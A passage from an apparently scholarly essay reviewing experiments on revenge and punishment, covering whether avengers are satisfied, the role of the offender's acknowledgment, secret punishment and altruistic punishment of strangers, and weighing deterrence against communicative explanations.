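Participants showed the strongest signs of having reached their goal when they had taken revenge and the offender signalled that he understood it. Without that signal, according to In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance*, revenge did not make aggressive thoughts less accessible. The task measured how quickly participants recognised aggressive words, so they didn't have to judge their own satisfaction or admit to enjoying revenge. But recognising aggressive words more slowly is not the same as feeling satisfied. An understanding reply might also just calm people down, although that alone wouldn't explain why it mattered that they had taken revenge themselves.

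### When bad luck does the punishing

Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt (2011), in *What gives victims satisfaction when they seek revenge?*, asked people how satisfied they were. Jarrett (2011), in *What makes revenge sweet?*, describes their three studies. In the first, 83 students wrote essays and swapped them for marking with a fictitious partner. Each student got an unfairly harsh mark that affected their pay. A lottery then either took money from the partner or let the student decide whether to take it. Some students could also exchange messages with the partner.

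Students whose partners lost money by chance were about as satisfied as those who could take revenge, as the comparative suffering hypothesis predicts. But among students who took revenge, those whose partner wrote back that he realized he had acted wrongly tended to be more satisfied. With only 83 students spread over several conditions, the study could have missed a difference in satisfaction between chance losses and revenge.

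The second study used course credit and gave students no chance to take revenge. Instead, a lottery made the unfair partner either lose or gain credit. Students whose partners lost credit were more satisfied than those whose partners gained it, but only if the partner acknowledged deserving the loss.

This result fits poorly with the idea that victims want to be feared. A partner who loses a lottery doesn't trace the loss to the victim or expect her to do it again, which are the second and third steps of the earlier list. The result also fits poorly with the experiment by Gollwitzer and Denzler, in which it mattered that participants had taken revenge. The students seem to have wanted the partner to agree that he had behaved badly, and to have cared less about who punished him.

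In the third study, students played an anagram game with a partner who contributed as much as they did and then proposed to keep most of the raffle tickets they had won. They could punish him by taking tickets away. Those who did were more satisfied than those who didn't, but only if the partner's message suggested that he understood the punishment. The students chose whether to punish, so those who did may have been angrier or more easily pleased to begin with. Comparing students who punished but received different messages avoids that problem.

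Gollwitzer and colleagues conclude that the comparative suffering hypothesis received only weak support and the understanding hypothesis much stronger support. This fairly summarizes the three studies together, although the first gave some support to both.

### An offender who understands and doesn't care

An offender's message can acknowledge the punishment without accepting it. *Get the Message* (Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer, 2014) reports three studies that separated acknowledgment from acceptance. Princeton University's *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014) describes one of them. Undergraduates had two minutes to solve anagrams at 10 cents each. Each student's partner was a computer program that the student believed was a person. It always solved one fewer anagram than the student and then asked for all the money. The students mostly suggested an even split, and the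 researchers averaged the two proposals. If the pair had earned $1.90, a student who proposed an even split would have received about 48 cents and the partner $1.42.

Most students could then reduce the partner's earnings. Those who did so received one of three responses:

- nothing at all;
- a message in which the partner noticed the reduction and admitted to being greedy, but saw nothing wrong with that and said he always took as much as he could;
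- a message in which the partner noticed the reduction, admitted to being greedy, and now saw what was wrong with it.

Students found punishment satisfying only when their partner's response was repentant, and only these students agreed that everyone had got what they deserved. Students who heard nothing or heard from an unrepentant partner were no more satisfied than students who had no chance to punish.

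The partner lost money in all three cases, so someone who wanted only to make him suffer should have been satisfied in all three. The result is also a problem for the simple form of the understanding hypothesis, because the unrepentant partner knew exactly why he had lost money. The deterrence account fits the result better, because a man who says that he always takes as much as he can has understood the punishment but will probably do the same again. In the inequality, *u* is 1, but *d*, the fall in his probability of offending, is close to zero.

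It is unclear how much an offender's acknowledgment adds to the punisher's satisfaction when the offender doesn't repent. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* (Funk and Mischkowski, 2022) reports that participants in the first of its three studies were more satisfied when they received feedback from the offender than when they received none. The Princeton experiment found no benefit from the unrepentant reply, but that reply was also insolent, which may have cancelled any benefit from the acknowledgment.

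The repentant partner said that he shouldn't be such a jerk. Perhaps the students enjoyed humbling him and cared little about his morals. In *Victims need more than power*, Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues (2022) examined this possibility in six studies with a total of 2,134 participants. They distinguished empowerment, meaning that the victim feels strong and respected again, from moral change in the offender.

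In two of the studies, people recalled taking revenge on someone who had treated them unfairly. They were more satisfied with the outcome if they felt more empowered or saw more moral change in the offender. Only moral change was associated with willingness to reconcile, according to an article by Fischer and colleagues for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Inaccurate memories could explain some of these results, because someone who has since made up with a friend may remember the friend as sorrier than he was.

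The other four studies used imaginary injustices, which let the researchers vary whether the offender replied that he respected the victim and thought her competent, and whether he said that he had been wrong and wouldn't do it again. Each statement increased both satisfaction and willingness to reconcile, and the one about moral change had larger effects. Repentance therefore satisfies victims partly for reasons other than making them feel powerful. Feeling powerful still matters, as we would expect if victims want to look like people it is unwise to exploit.

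### Punishers who felt worse

*The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) reports the best-known evidence against the idea that revenge satisfies the person who takes it. In the first experiment, students, usually in groups of four, played a public goods game in which software secretly controlled the moves of each student's three fellow players. One of the simulated players urged everybody to cooperate and then stopped contributing. The students finished with $2.51 on average and the free-rider with $5.59.

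Fifteen students could then fine the other players anonymously, paying 5 cents for every 15 cents they took away, and 14 of them fined the free-rider. Another 15 never heard about fines, and a further 15, the forecasters, predicted how they would feel if they could impose one. A third experiment, with 75 students, added a group who saw another player fine the free-rider $1.65. The figures are average mood ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher means better.

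| | First experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Could punish | 3.52 | 3.74 |
| Never heard about punishment | 4.79 | 4.58 |
| Saw another player punish | – | 4.33 |
| Predicted mood after punishing | 4.53 | 4.43 |
| Predicted mood after seeing another player punish | – | 4.39 |

Students who could punish felt worse than students who never had the option, by about 1.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.1 in the third. These are large differences from small groups. With 15 students in each group, the first result is compatible with a true difference of about 0.4 to 1.9 standard deviations. The similar result in the third experiment strengthens the evidence, although the same researchers ran it with students from the same university.

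People did not predict this. In the second experiment, 98 students who only imagined the game expected their mood to rise from 2.36 to 4.33 if they punished the free-rider and to 4.76 if someone else did. In the third, students who hadn't been able to punish thought they would have felt better if they had punished the free-rider.

Carlsmith and colleagues attribute the disappointment to rumination. Right after the first game, both groups were thinking about the free-rider a great deal. Ten minutes later, those who never heard about punishment had mostly stopped (2.67 on a seven-point scale), but the punishers hadn't (4.33). Fining her perhaps made it harder for them to dismiss the matter as trivial. However, the statistical evidence that rumination lowered their mood is marginal, and the evidence that low mood kept them ruminating is about as strong.

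The fine may also have been too small to satisfy anyone who wanted the free-rider to end up no better off than her victims. After the average fine of $1.65, she still had about $4.06, while the student who had paid to punish her had about $2.00. Students who saw somebody else fine her were no happier than those who never heard about fines. This is only weak evidence against comparative suffering, because the fine left her well ahead and so was not a good test of whether equal suffering satisfies.

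Funk and colleagues emphasise that Carlsmith's punishers also got no reply from the free-rider, so they didn't know whether she had understood or cared. When Funk and colleagues told participants whether they would hear back from the offender, people predicted their own satisfaction accurately. On this view, Carlsmith's forecasters may have been wrong only because they pictured a free-rider who understood why she was punished.

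This explains the mistaken predictions quite well, but it doesn't fully explain the low mood. In the Princeton experiment, students who punished and heard nothing were as dissatisfied as students who couldn't punish. In Carlsmith's experiments, students who punished and heard nothing felt clearly worse than those who never had the option. The results may differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Carlsmith and colleagues asked people how pleased, irritated or vengeful they felt, while Funk and colleagues measured satisfaction with the justice of the outcome. After sending in her form, Priya could be sure that Tom got what he deserved and still be in a bad mood.

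Carlsmith's finding may not be typical either. *The Pleasure of Revenge Predicts Both Vengeful and Benevolent Motivations* (Dyduch-Hazar, Mrozinski and Golec de Zavala, 2024) describes three studies with 860 participants, who reported more positive and less negative feelings after revenge. Those who enjoyed it more felt more benevolent afterwards toward the person who had provoked them but also wanted more revenge, which is hard to explain if the desire for revenge fades once it is satisfied.

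### Pleasure that lasts a moment

A questionnaire may miss the pleasure of revenge if it lasts only a few seconds and the person then feels bad for ten minutes. The psychologists Andreas Eder and Vanessa Mitschke therefore looked for signs of pleasure that people don't have to report. *Revenge is sweet* (Warren, 2021) describes two of their experiments. Participants played a reaction-time game against two fictitious opponents, and the winner of a round could blast another player with noise. One opponent kept targeting the participant, while the other had no preferred target.

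In a separate task, participants tried to select which opponent to punish by pressing a key at the right moment. On some trials the computer secretly made the choice, so the researchers could compare the two punishments without the participant's own choice affecting the result. After each trial, participants saw a Chinese character and rated it as pleasant or unpleasant. The researchers assumed that a momentary good feeling would make the character seem more pleasant.

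Participants who had been seeking revenge liked the characters better after punishing the bully than after punishing the other opponent. Those who hadn't been seeking revenge showed no such difference. But a second experiment added trials in which nobody was punished, and the revenge-seekers liked the characters best after those. Punishing someone seems to feel bad, but somewhat less so when the person deserves it. Warren adds that researchers disagree about what such ratings measure.

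Facial expressions showed a similar pattern. The University of Würzburg's *Controlling aggression in the act of revenge* (2022) reports experiments in which electrodes recorded activity in the muscles that furrow the brow, lift the corners of the mouth and tighten around the eyes. Participants' faces showed pleasure when an opponent who had provoked them appeared to be in pain from their noise blast. They showed little pleasure when he looked sad, or when the opponent had not provoked them.

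People also retaliate less after seeing their opponent in pain. Eder, Mitschke and Gollwitzer (2020), in *What stops revenge taking?*, ran four experiments with 191 participants. An opponent gave the participant three loud blasts, and the participant then won twice and could retaliate each time. After the first retaliation, a video supposedly showed the opponent's live reaction. If he looked in pain, participants reduced the next blast by about 0.6 of a level on a five-level scale. Across the four experiments, seeing a pained rather than a calm face had a correlation of 0.39 with reducing the punishment, a moderate effect. An angry face made essentially no difference (0.02), and the effect of a sad face was too small to distinguish from chance (0.16).

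Eder and colleagues regard this as evidence against the understanding hypothesis. They reason that an angry opponent evidently doesn't accept his punishment, so participants should have punished him harder, and they didn't. This is a rather indirect test, since no opponent ever said that he understood. Nor is it clear that the participants who stopped were satisfied. Their ratings of satisfaction and of whether people got what they deserved did not vary with the opponent's reaction, so they may have stopped out of pity or guilt. (The researchers also left out 57 people who hadn't retaliated in the first place, and about four in five of the rest were women, watching only men.)

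### Whether acknowledgment is necessary

People can take pleasure in revenge without any acknowledgment from the perpetrator. Eder and Mitschke's participants showed pleasure at an opponent's pain although he had acknowledged nothing. Crowds in Washington and New York cheered at the news that American forces had killed Osama bin Laden, who could no longer acknowledge anything. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that the psychologist Eadeh cited those crowds as a reason to doubt that revenge only makes people feel worse. So if "satisfy" includes any pleasure at all, Gollwitzer's research group is wrong to state, on the website of LMU Munich's *Chair of Social Psychology*, that revenge can satisfy only if the perpetrator understands the reason for it.

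There is better support for the narrower claim that victims feel justice has been done only if the offender understands why they took revenge, but this still goes too far. In the first study by Gollwitzer and colleagues, victims were about as satisfied when the offender suffered a chance loss as when they had the opportunity for revenge. The other studies that seem to show that understanding is necessary mostly found no benefit when the offender stayed silent or unrepentant, and small experiments often miss modest benefits.

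The evidence that acknowledgment makes revenge more satisfying is much stronger. Studies have repeated the finding with essays, anagrams, and both imagined and remembered injustices. However, Gollwitzer is an author of all these papers, so they are variations by overlapping teams rather than independent replications. The data support only the comparative claim that acknowledgment makes revenge more satisfying, especially when the offender also repents.

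The grievances in the laboratory were also trivial. Research on real crime victims has looked more at offenders' prison sentences and other punishments than at their acknowledgment. *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes* reviews three studies of whether victims feel less vengeful when the offender is punished more harshly. Two found that they do, but in one of these the association disappeared after controlling for symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The third found no effect several years after the trial. An offender's suffering may bring victims some relief, but it doesn't reliably end their wish for revenge.

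### A frightened offender and a reformed one

Avengers' satisfaction at an offender's moral change fits deterrence, because an offender who thinks he was wrong is less likely to do it again. It fits moral-communication theories, such as communicative retributivism, equally well, because they hold that censure succeeds when the offender accepts it. A communicative retributivist would want an offender to repent even if he would never have another chance to offend.

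The two accounts differ on an offender who is frightened but unconvinced. Suppose Tom writes to Priya that he still sees nothing wrong with what he did, but will never risk it with her again. Her revenge has succeeded if she wanted to deter him, but failed if she wanted him to accept that he had wronged her. The replies in these experiments don't distinguish between the accounts, because Funk's unrepentant partner neither accepted the criticism nor promised to stop, and Fischer's repentant offender did both.

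Repentance may protect victims more than deterrence requires. In Petersen and colleagues' terms, fear raises only Tom's monitored ratio, the weight he gives to Priya's welfare when she might find out. A real change of heart raises his intrinsic ratio, which protects her when she isn't looking. Victims have good reason to prefer a change of heart, but in McCullough's model it is forgiveness that serves to raise the intrinsic ratio. The link between moral change and willingness to reconcile suggests that a repentant reply may satisfy victims partly by making forgiveness safe. Repentance is also easy to fake, and one question Funk had yet to answer, according to Princeton University, was when people believe it.

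It is also unclear whether the prospect of this satisfaction leads people to punish. Funk and Mischkowski had groups of four play a single public goods game for real money, in which a player could spend €1 to take €4 from another. Some players knew they would later learn how each of the others judged their own contribution and whether they would act differently in future. The rest knew they wouldn't. Among the 203 players who understood the game, those who expected this feedback punished no more than those who didn't. This is only weak evidence against the deterrence account, because an offender can learn from punishment without the punisher hearing about it. But it does suggest that what makes people feel better after punishing may not be what makes them punish, so their choices about what to tell the offender matter as well as their feelings.

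## Secret punishment and the wish to be understood

When Priya uses the confidential form, Tom loses money but learns nothing from it. In most experiments a penalty both harms and teaches, because a player who loses money knows that somebody took it and can usually guess why. Because secret punishment removes the lesson and leaves the harm, it is the sharpest test of whether revenge is for deterrence. By the earlier inequality, it brings the punisher no return, however often the two people will meet again.

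Secret punishment can't be explained by saying that people react as if they would meet again, which is how defenders of deterrence often explain punishment in one-off games. Even if Priya expected to sit next to Tom for thirty years, a penalty he never noticed wouldn't make him treat her any better. A defender would have to say that people don't fully believe the punishment is secret, or that secrecy doesn't affect their anger.

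A 2010 experiment by Fudenberg and Pathak came close to this test. They postponed punishment until the players had finished interacting, and players still punished a good deal. But as Crockett and colleagues point out, an offender who learns of his punishment in a laboratory may behave better outside it.

### Paying to punish in secret

Crockett and colleagues recruited 111 men in Zurich to act as punishers. Each played 54 anonymous trust games, each with different people. The punisher and a bystander each entrusted 5 Swiss francs to a trustee, and the researchers multiplied the money by a number between two and six. The trustee returned none, a quarter or half of one player's money, while a computer decided what the other player got back. The punisher was a possible victim in games where the trustee decided about the punisher's money, and a third party in games where the trustee decided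 about the bystander's.

The punisher could then pay to take twice that amount from the trustee. In open games, the trustee would learn by letter whether the punisher had punished him and by how much. In hidden games, he would get only his money. He couldn't tell from the amount whether anyone had punished him, because he knew neither the multiplier nor what the computer had returned. The punishers had to pass a quiz on this difference before they started. The researchers paid out one of the 54 games, chosen at random.

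Suppose a punisher secretly takes more from a trustee who returned nothing than from one who returned half. He can't be trying to deter the trustee, but he may only dislike seeing someone else end up so much richer. Crockett and colleagues therefore added games in which the computer chose both returns. The payoffs are the same in these games, so someone who dislikes inequality, or who is spiteful, should punish just as much. If he punishes more when the trustee chose to return nothing, he is responding to the choice, which the researchers count as retribution. Comparing open with hidden punishment of the same choice then shows how much more he will pay for the trustee to find out.

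Victims did punish in secret, and they punished a deliberate refusal to return money more than the same result from a computer. Third parties made this distinction too, but only when the trustee had returned nothing. Both groups punished more often and spent more when the trustee would find out. The table gives effect sizes for how strongly their punishment depended on what the trustee had returned (by convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large).

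| | Open punishment | Hidden punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Victims: whether they punished | 1.08 | 0.61 |
| Victims: how much they spent | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Third parties: whether they punished | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Third parties: how much they spent | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The last figure falls just short of statistical significance. All the figures measure how reliably the men distinguished between fair and unfair trustees, and we can't convert them into francs.

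Secret punishment shows that a wish to deter can't be the only motive. The extra punishment in open games is harder to interpret. Crockett and colleagues attribute it mainly to a wish to communicate norms, which could deter the trustee from cheating other people. But the punisher would never deal with this trustee again, so by the inequality open punishment was as useless to him as hidden punishment. The men responded to whether the trustee would learn of the punishment, which is one condition for deterrence, even though another condition, future dealings with him, was missing. They may also have wanted the letter to hurt. Crockett and colleagues cite evidence that people in a dictator game give more when they expect a written message from the recipient, so words alone can evidently be unpleasant.

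Deliberate unfairness increased punishment more among victims than among third parties, but victims did not pay reliably more than third parties for the trustee to find out. The second result counts slightly against the deterrence account, under which victims have the most to gain from teaching the offender a lesson.

Hidden punishment may still have a function other than deterrence. According to Crockett and colleagues, punishment in most evolutionary models works by making cheats less successful, which leaves fewer of them in later generations. The cheats don't have to know why they are doing badly. Making a cheat poorer could also serve the competitive function that Raihani and Bshary describe.

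### What the punishers said about themselves

After the last game, the men rated on a five-point scale how much various motives had influenced them. Deterrent motives averaged 3.06 and retributive ones 1.75. Taken at face value, these answers would mean that men who had just paid to punish people in secret mostly wanted to teach them a lesson.

The ratings of deterrence have some basis in what the men did. Those who gave higher ratings also showed a larger gap between open and hidden punishment of trustees who returned nothing (a correlation of 0.42). The ratings of retribution predicted nothing. Their correlation with the extra secret punishment of deliberate unfairness was 0.02. (Judging by the reported significance levels, both correlations come from about 45 of the 111 men, presumably those who punished at all.)

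Crockett and colleagues suggest that people may not know their own motives, or may prefer not to admit to vengeful ones. Either would be a reason to distrust what people say in surveys about whether they punish to prevent future harm, whichever answer they give.

### Offenders who notice nothing

Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues raised much the same problem in *Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound* (2013). Researchers had taken people's willingness to pay for punishment as a sign that ordinary people are retributivists. But the punishers in that research expected their targets to know about the punishment, so they may have been paying to express disapproval.

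In their first study, 74 people recruited online imagined a game in which one player could destroy up to $2 of another player's money. Participants then chose whether to get $4 and give the destructive player a $4 bonus, get $3 and give him $1, or get $2 and give him nothing. Half the participants read that he knew about the bonus and would know if they reduced it. The others read that he didn't know about the bonus and would never find out. Whether he would know made no difference to how they chose.

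Another study, with 180 people, used real money and also found that people were no less likely to punish an offender who would never know he had been punished. An offender who did as much damage as he could left all three players with ten tokens each, so reducing his bonus made the outcome less equal. The study is therefore better evidence than most games provide that a dislike of inequality doesn't explain the punishment.

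Nadelhoffer and colleagues therefore confirm that people punish in secret, but they didn't find the gap between open and hidden punishment that Crockett and colleagues found. I think the size and design of the studies explain this. Nadelhoffer's first study compared two groups of about 37 people. The last divided 180 people among five conditions, only two of which involved deciding whether to punish the offender. Studies with groups that small could easily miss a difference of twenty percentage points. Crockett's men each made many decisions about both open and hidden punishment, which makes a small difference much easier to detect, but also makes it easier for participants to notice what the researchers are varying and conclude that it ought to matter.

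### Settling for a smaller fine

An offender who knows he has been punished may still not know why. Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020) open *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!* with a case much like Priya's. They then ask how much people care about what the offender loses, how he feels about it, and what he believes.

In the first study, 194 people imagined that a partner had given them 85 percent of a shared task for the same pay. They could cut the partner's $1 bonus by any amount and choose one of four messages or none. Most (87 percent) cut the bonus, and the average cut across all participants was 76 cents. Among those who cut it, 63 percent chose a message that gave the reason, and only 8 percent chose one that revealed the loss without explaining it. Some of the harshest punishers sent no message, and one of them said the partner didn't deserve an explanation.

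Since people gave up nothing to send a message, these choices don't show how much they value being understood. The main experiment therefore made them give something up. Online, each pair of participants had to adjust 50 sliders on a screen, and each person was paid $1.50. One member, the allocator, divided the work, but could choose only between doing 10 of the sliders and doing 5. The other, the recipient, didn't know about this limit, so every recipient thought their partner was selfish.

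Each recipient then learned that they and the allocator would each get a surprise bonus of $1. The recipient could leave the allocator's bonus alone, cut it by 50 cents or cut it by 90 cents. An allocator who lost 90 cents would receive the remaining 10 without learning that the bonus had been larger. The conditions, with about 200 recipients in each, differed in what the allocator would learn from a 50-cent cut.

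| What the allocator would learn from a 50-cent cut | Chose no cut | Chose 50 cents | Chose 90 cents | Average cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 20% | 43% | 48 cents |
| That the bonus was 50 cents smaller | 31% | 26% | 42% | 51 cents |
| That, and the reason | 34% | 41% | 25% | 43 cents |
| That, the reason, and that the partner had decided | 32% | 34% | 34% | 48 cents |

The second and third rows make the most informative comparison, because the allocator would know about the loss in both but the reason only in the third. Adding the reason raised the share who chose the 50-cent cut by 15 percentage points. The share who left the bonus alone hardly changed, so nearly all of this increase came from people who would otherwise have taken 90 cents. Roughly two in five of these severe punishers took 40 cents less so that the allocator would know the reason.

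Angry people did this too. Among the 242 recipients who said that the allocator's decision had made them angry, the share choosing the 50-cent cut rose from 16 percent when the allocator would learn nothing to 51 percent when he would learn the reason. (Nearly a third of all recipients strongly suspected that their partner was a computer program, but leaving them out did not change the main results.)

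Punishing was free, however, so the experiment shows how people trade severity against explanation, not how much they would pay for either. The effect on the allocators was also modest. Averaged over everyone, the cut fell by about eight cents when punishers could give the reason.

Recipients didn't expect an explanation to make the allocator feel much worse. When Molnar and colleagues asked them to predict his feelings on a scale from −100 to 100, they predicted −43 if he learned only of the loss and −45 if he also learned the reason. They expected an allocator who unknowingly lost 90 cents to feel roughly neutral. A recipient who mainly wanted the allocator to suffer should therefore have switched to the 50-cent cut once the allocator would learn of it. Few did, but the rise from 20 to 26 percent is compatible with a true increase of up to 15 points, so we can't dismiss the wish to cause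 suffering.

### Whether the wish to explain is a wish to deter

Molnar and colleagues also asked recipients whether each choice would make the allocator treat other people better or worse in future. Recipients thought that a 50-cent cut would improve his behaviour if he knew about it, and those who expected more improvement were more likely to choose it. So some probably wanted to teach him a lesson. But when the researchers adjusted for these expectations, the effect of giving the reason fell only from 15.0 to 12.4 points. They conclude that most of the effect comes from people caring about the allocator's beliefs in themselves.

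This adjustment is not decisive. A single rating measures someone's expectations only roughly, and adjusting for a rough measure usually removes too little. On the other hand, recipients gave the rating after they had chosen, and some may have justified their choice by persuading themselves it would do good. *It's Not About the Money. It's About Sending a Message!* claims more cautiously, in a later abstract covering three studies, that deterrence motives can't be the only explanation. The paper was published in *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* in 2023 with the new subtitle *Avengers want offenders to understand the reason for revenge*, according to *Andras Molnar*, a profile from IMPRS LIFE, a Max Planck research school.

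Even a perfect adjustment would concern only people's proximate motives. Someone who thinks that revenge evolved to deter can accept that avengers want to be understood and that they expect nothing further from it, because people who felt dissatisfied until the offender knew the reason would have deterred offenders more reliably. On this view, the recipients were acting on this feeling in a situation where it happened to be useless.

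I find this reply persuasive as a defence, but it doesn't make the experiment evidence for deterrence, because communicative retributivists would predict the same wish to explain. The reply also doesn't account for the 63 percent who cut the bonus when the allocator would learn nothing.

### Why naming the punisher did not help

The share of recipients who chose the 50-cent option fell from 41 to 34 percent when the allocator would be told that his partner had decided on the cut. If recipients wanted to protect themselves, the share should have risen. The fall may be due to chance, but even the upper end of the usual margin of error is a rise of only about two percentage points.

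Several explanations for this are compatible with deterrence. An allocator who loses money "because you were unfair to your partner" can probably guess who was responsible. The partner was also an anonymous stranger, so even the fullest message didn't tell the allocator whom to treat better next time. Or recipients may have been wary of retaliation out of habit, even though allocators couldn't retaliate.

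Recipients may also have worried about how they would look. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* presents a formal model in which people deciding whether to punish consider what observers will infer about their motives. A cut with a reason but no name looks like an official decision by whoever runs the study, but adding a name could make it look like one person getting even. Participants in the hypothetical version didn't seem to mind this much, though. Of the 106 who cut the bonus and gave a reason, 79 chose the message that also said who had decided.

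The result is harder to reconcile with the wish to feel powerful, one of the two motives that Fischer and colleagues compared. A victim who wanted to regain status would presumably want credit for the punishment, but one who wanted the offender to see that he had been wrong could stay anonymous.

### Where the two experiments disagree

Crockett and colleagues say their results are unambiguous evidence of retribution, while Molnar and colleagues say they find very little evidence for purely retributive preferences. Most of this disagreement is about what "retributive" means. For Crockett and colleagues, a retributive punisher gets satisfaction from making a norm-breaker poorer, whether or not he notices. Molnar and colleagues call a concern with the offender's money "distributive" and keep "retributive" for the wish to make him suffer, which requires him to notice.

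The data on secret punishment agree fairly well despite the different labels. In both experiments, people took money from offenders who would never know. The 63 percent figure in Molnar's experiment is high, but it doesn't show how many of those people were retributive in Crockett's sense. Every recipient had an unfair partner, and no computer divided the work, so some may only have wanted to make up for the unequal workload. Crockett's evidence is better on this point because the men punished a trustee's choice more than the same outcome from a computer, and spent their own money to do it.

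The two teams disagree about what people gain from punishing openly. The men in Crockett's experiment punished more when the trustee would learn that someone had punished him. In Molnar's experiment, whether the offender learned the reason for his loss made a large difference, while merely learning of the loss made little. Molnar and colleagues argue that Crockett's experiment couldn't separate a wish for the offender to suffer from a wish for him to understand, since a trustee who got the letter might do both.

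That seems right to me, and it suggests a way to reconcile the results. A trustee who kept everything and then heard that a player had fined him would hardly need to ask why. An allocator who read only that his bonus was 50 cents smaller might blame a technical problem or the people running the study. Crockett's letter may have worked more like Molnar's message that gave the reason than the one that mentioned only the loss. If so, both experiments show that people value the offender's understanding. But Crockett's letter also revealed that the punisher was responsible, and nobody has tested whether the men would have paid as much for a letter that left this out.

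### Punishment as a message

If people punish partly to tell offenders something, they should care how clear the message is as well as how much the punishment hurts. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) argue that people treat punishment as a signal to interpret as well as a harm to avoid. They found that people expect harmless punishments that communicate something to work as well as harmful ones. According to *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*, an earlier summary of the same four experiments, people sometimes even prefer the harmless kind. People also expect offenders to learn more when the message is easier to infer.

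These findings are about what people expect, and a punishment that everybody expects to work may still fail. But they weaken the contrast between communicating and deterring. A message can deter if the offender learns from it that the victim noticed and won't put up with it again. Someone who wanted only to deter, and who believed that a harmless message would do this as well as a fine, should choose the message and save the money.

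In research cited by Crockett and colleagues, people imposed less material punishment when they could express their feelings, which fits the trade that Molnar's recipients made. But these experiments don't show that an explanation can replace the whole punishment. In Molnar's main experiment, nobody could give the reason without also cutting the bonus. In the hypothetical version they could, and only 3 of the 194 participants did, but the messages made little sense in that case, since they would have told the partner that he was getting the full dollar because he had been unfair.

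Molnar and colleagues also analysed nearly 100 true revenge stories from outside the laboratory, posted on the question-and-answer website Quora, according to Chicago Booth Review's *What Revenge Seekers Are Really After*. The best predictor of a story's views and upvotes was whether the offender learned why he was being punished, over and above whether he suffered. Views and upvotes reflect what readers like, which may differ from what the avengers wanted. Readers may just find a story more complete when the villain realises what has happened to him.

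Real victims seem to differ. For *Talking punishment*, Batchelor interviewed 40 victims of crime about communicating with the offender. Some saw this as an alternative to punishment, while others thought the two were unrelated. The first group resemble the recipients who gave up 40 cents of punishment for an explanation. Molnar and colleagues hope that victims who can address the offender will settle lawsuits for less, and note that laws protecting apologies are associated with faster and smaller settlements. But such laws mostly make it safer for the offender to speak, so they may work because victims hear an apology rather than because victims get to explain themselves.

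An offender may also misunderstand a message that seems clear to its sender. In research described in MIT's *Learning from punishment*, Radkani and Saxe asked people to judge an authority in an imaginary society before and after it punished somebody. People's prior beliefs affected what they learned about the authority's motives and about how wrong the act was. If Tom already thinks that Priya envies him, a bad rating with her name on it may only reinforce that belief. An anonymous rating that gave the reason might teach him more about how wrong it is to steal credit, but less about Priya.

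De Vel-Palumbo and colleagues (2023), in *Making sense of punishment*, think that how offenders interpret punishment may explain why it works in some cases and fails in others, a question that decades of research have largely left unsettled. Avengers outside the laboratory don't have Molnar's ready-made messages to choose from. Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues (2019) asked a varied sample of people to describe an act of revenge they had taken and the offence that led to it. Independent raters then judged how severe each act was and what area of life it concerned. The researchers' conclusion is the paper's title, *Real-life revenge may not effectively deter norm violations*.

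## Why people punish strangers they will never meet again

A stranger who knows why someone punished him may learn a lot, unlike the target of a secret punishment, but the people who benefit are those he meets next. By the earlier inequality, revenge on him does not benefit the avenger if nobody else is watching. Many people in laboratory experiments take revenge anyway, and theorists have argued about why for more than twenty years.

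### Reforming a free-rider for other people's benefit

In Fehr and Gächter's public goods games of 2000, players in the reshuffled groups still had some chance of meeting the same free-rider again. Fehr and Gächter removed that chance in an experiment published in 2002. They had 240 students play in groups of four, for six rounds with punishment and six without, and formed new groups after every round so that players knew they wouldn't meet the same person twice.

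Each player had 20 units a round. For every unit contributed, each of the four players received 0.4 units, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 between them. When punishment was allowed, a player could then spend one unit to take three from another player.

Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The contributors finish with 24 units each and the free-rider with 44. One contributor then spends 4 units to fine the free-rider 12. If the fine leads him to contribute all 20 units in the next round, each of his three new partners gains 8 units, but the punisher gains nothing because she is now in another group.

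In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, players punished others even though they would not meet them again. Over six rounds, 84 percent punished at least once, and 34 percent more than five times. In about three quarters of cases, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. Contributions rose when players could punish and fell when they couldn't. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free-riders, and they call it altruistic because the punisher pays for it and gets no material gain.

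In *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms*, Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter (2002) use the term "strong reciprocity" for this tendency to cooperate when treated fairly and to punish those who don't cooperate. They argue that it challenges the assumption that people are self-interested. Strong reciprocity theorists conclude that people punish to benefit the group and gain nothing personally.

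The experiment supports the claim about personal return better than the claim about the group. Other people benefited, but that doesn't show that the punishers wanted them to. Someone who was simply angry, or who disliked being poorer than the free-rider, would also have fined him.

The benefit to the group might still be the ultimate function of the anger. Many strong reciprocity theorists argue that people who punish do worse than others in their group who leave it to them, but that a group with many punishers may cooperate better and so defeat its rivals. If this is right, punishing strangers does serve to deter, but it protects the group and not the punisher in particular. Migration is the weak point of this explanation, because if people often move between groups, the groups soon become alike and competition between them has few differences to select.

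### Anger from a smaller world

Hagen and Hammerstein (*Game theory and human evolution*, 2006) criticised the version of this explanation in which groups compete through their cultural norms. They concluded that the experiments had exposed limits in how economists and evolutionary biologists picture the mind. The mismatch hypothesis describes one possible limit. If our ancestors lived in small groups, where they would keep meeting anyone who cheated them, it would have served them well to get angry as if every cheat would be met again. On this hypothesis, students who face strangers through a computer network have inherited the same anger, though it no longer helps them when there will be no second meeting.

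The main objection is that people can tell one-time encounters from repeated ones. Students in O'Gorman's study were less willing to help a stranger they were unlikely to meet again, and bystanders in Kurzban's experiments punished less when nobody would know about it. We would not expect either result if people always acted as though they lived in a village, where people meet again and hear what others have done.

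But the same students were no less keen to punish a cheat who was leaving town. Anyone who uses this result to defend the mismatch hypothesis has to explain why natural selection would have left anger so much cruder than sympathy.

### The more expensive mistake

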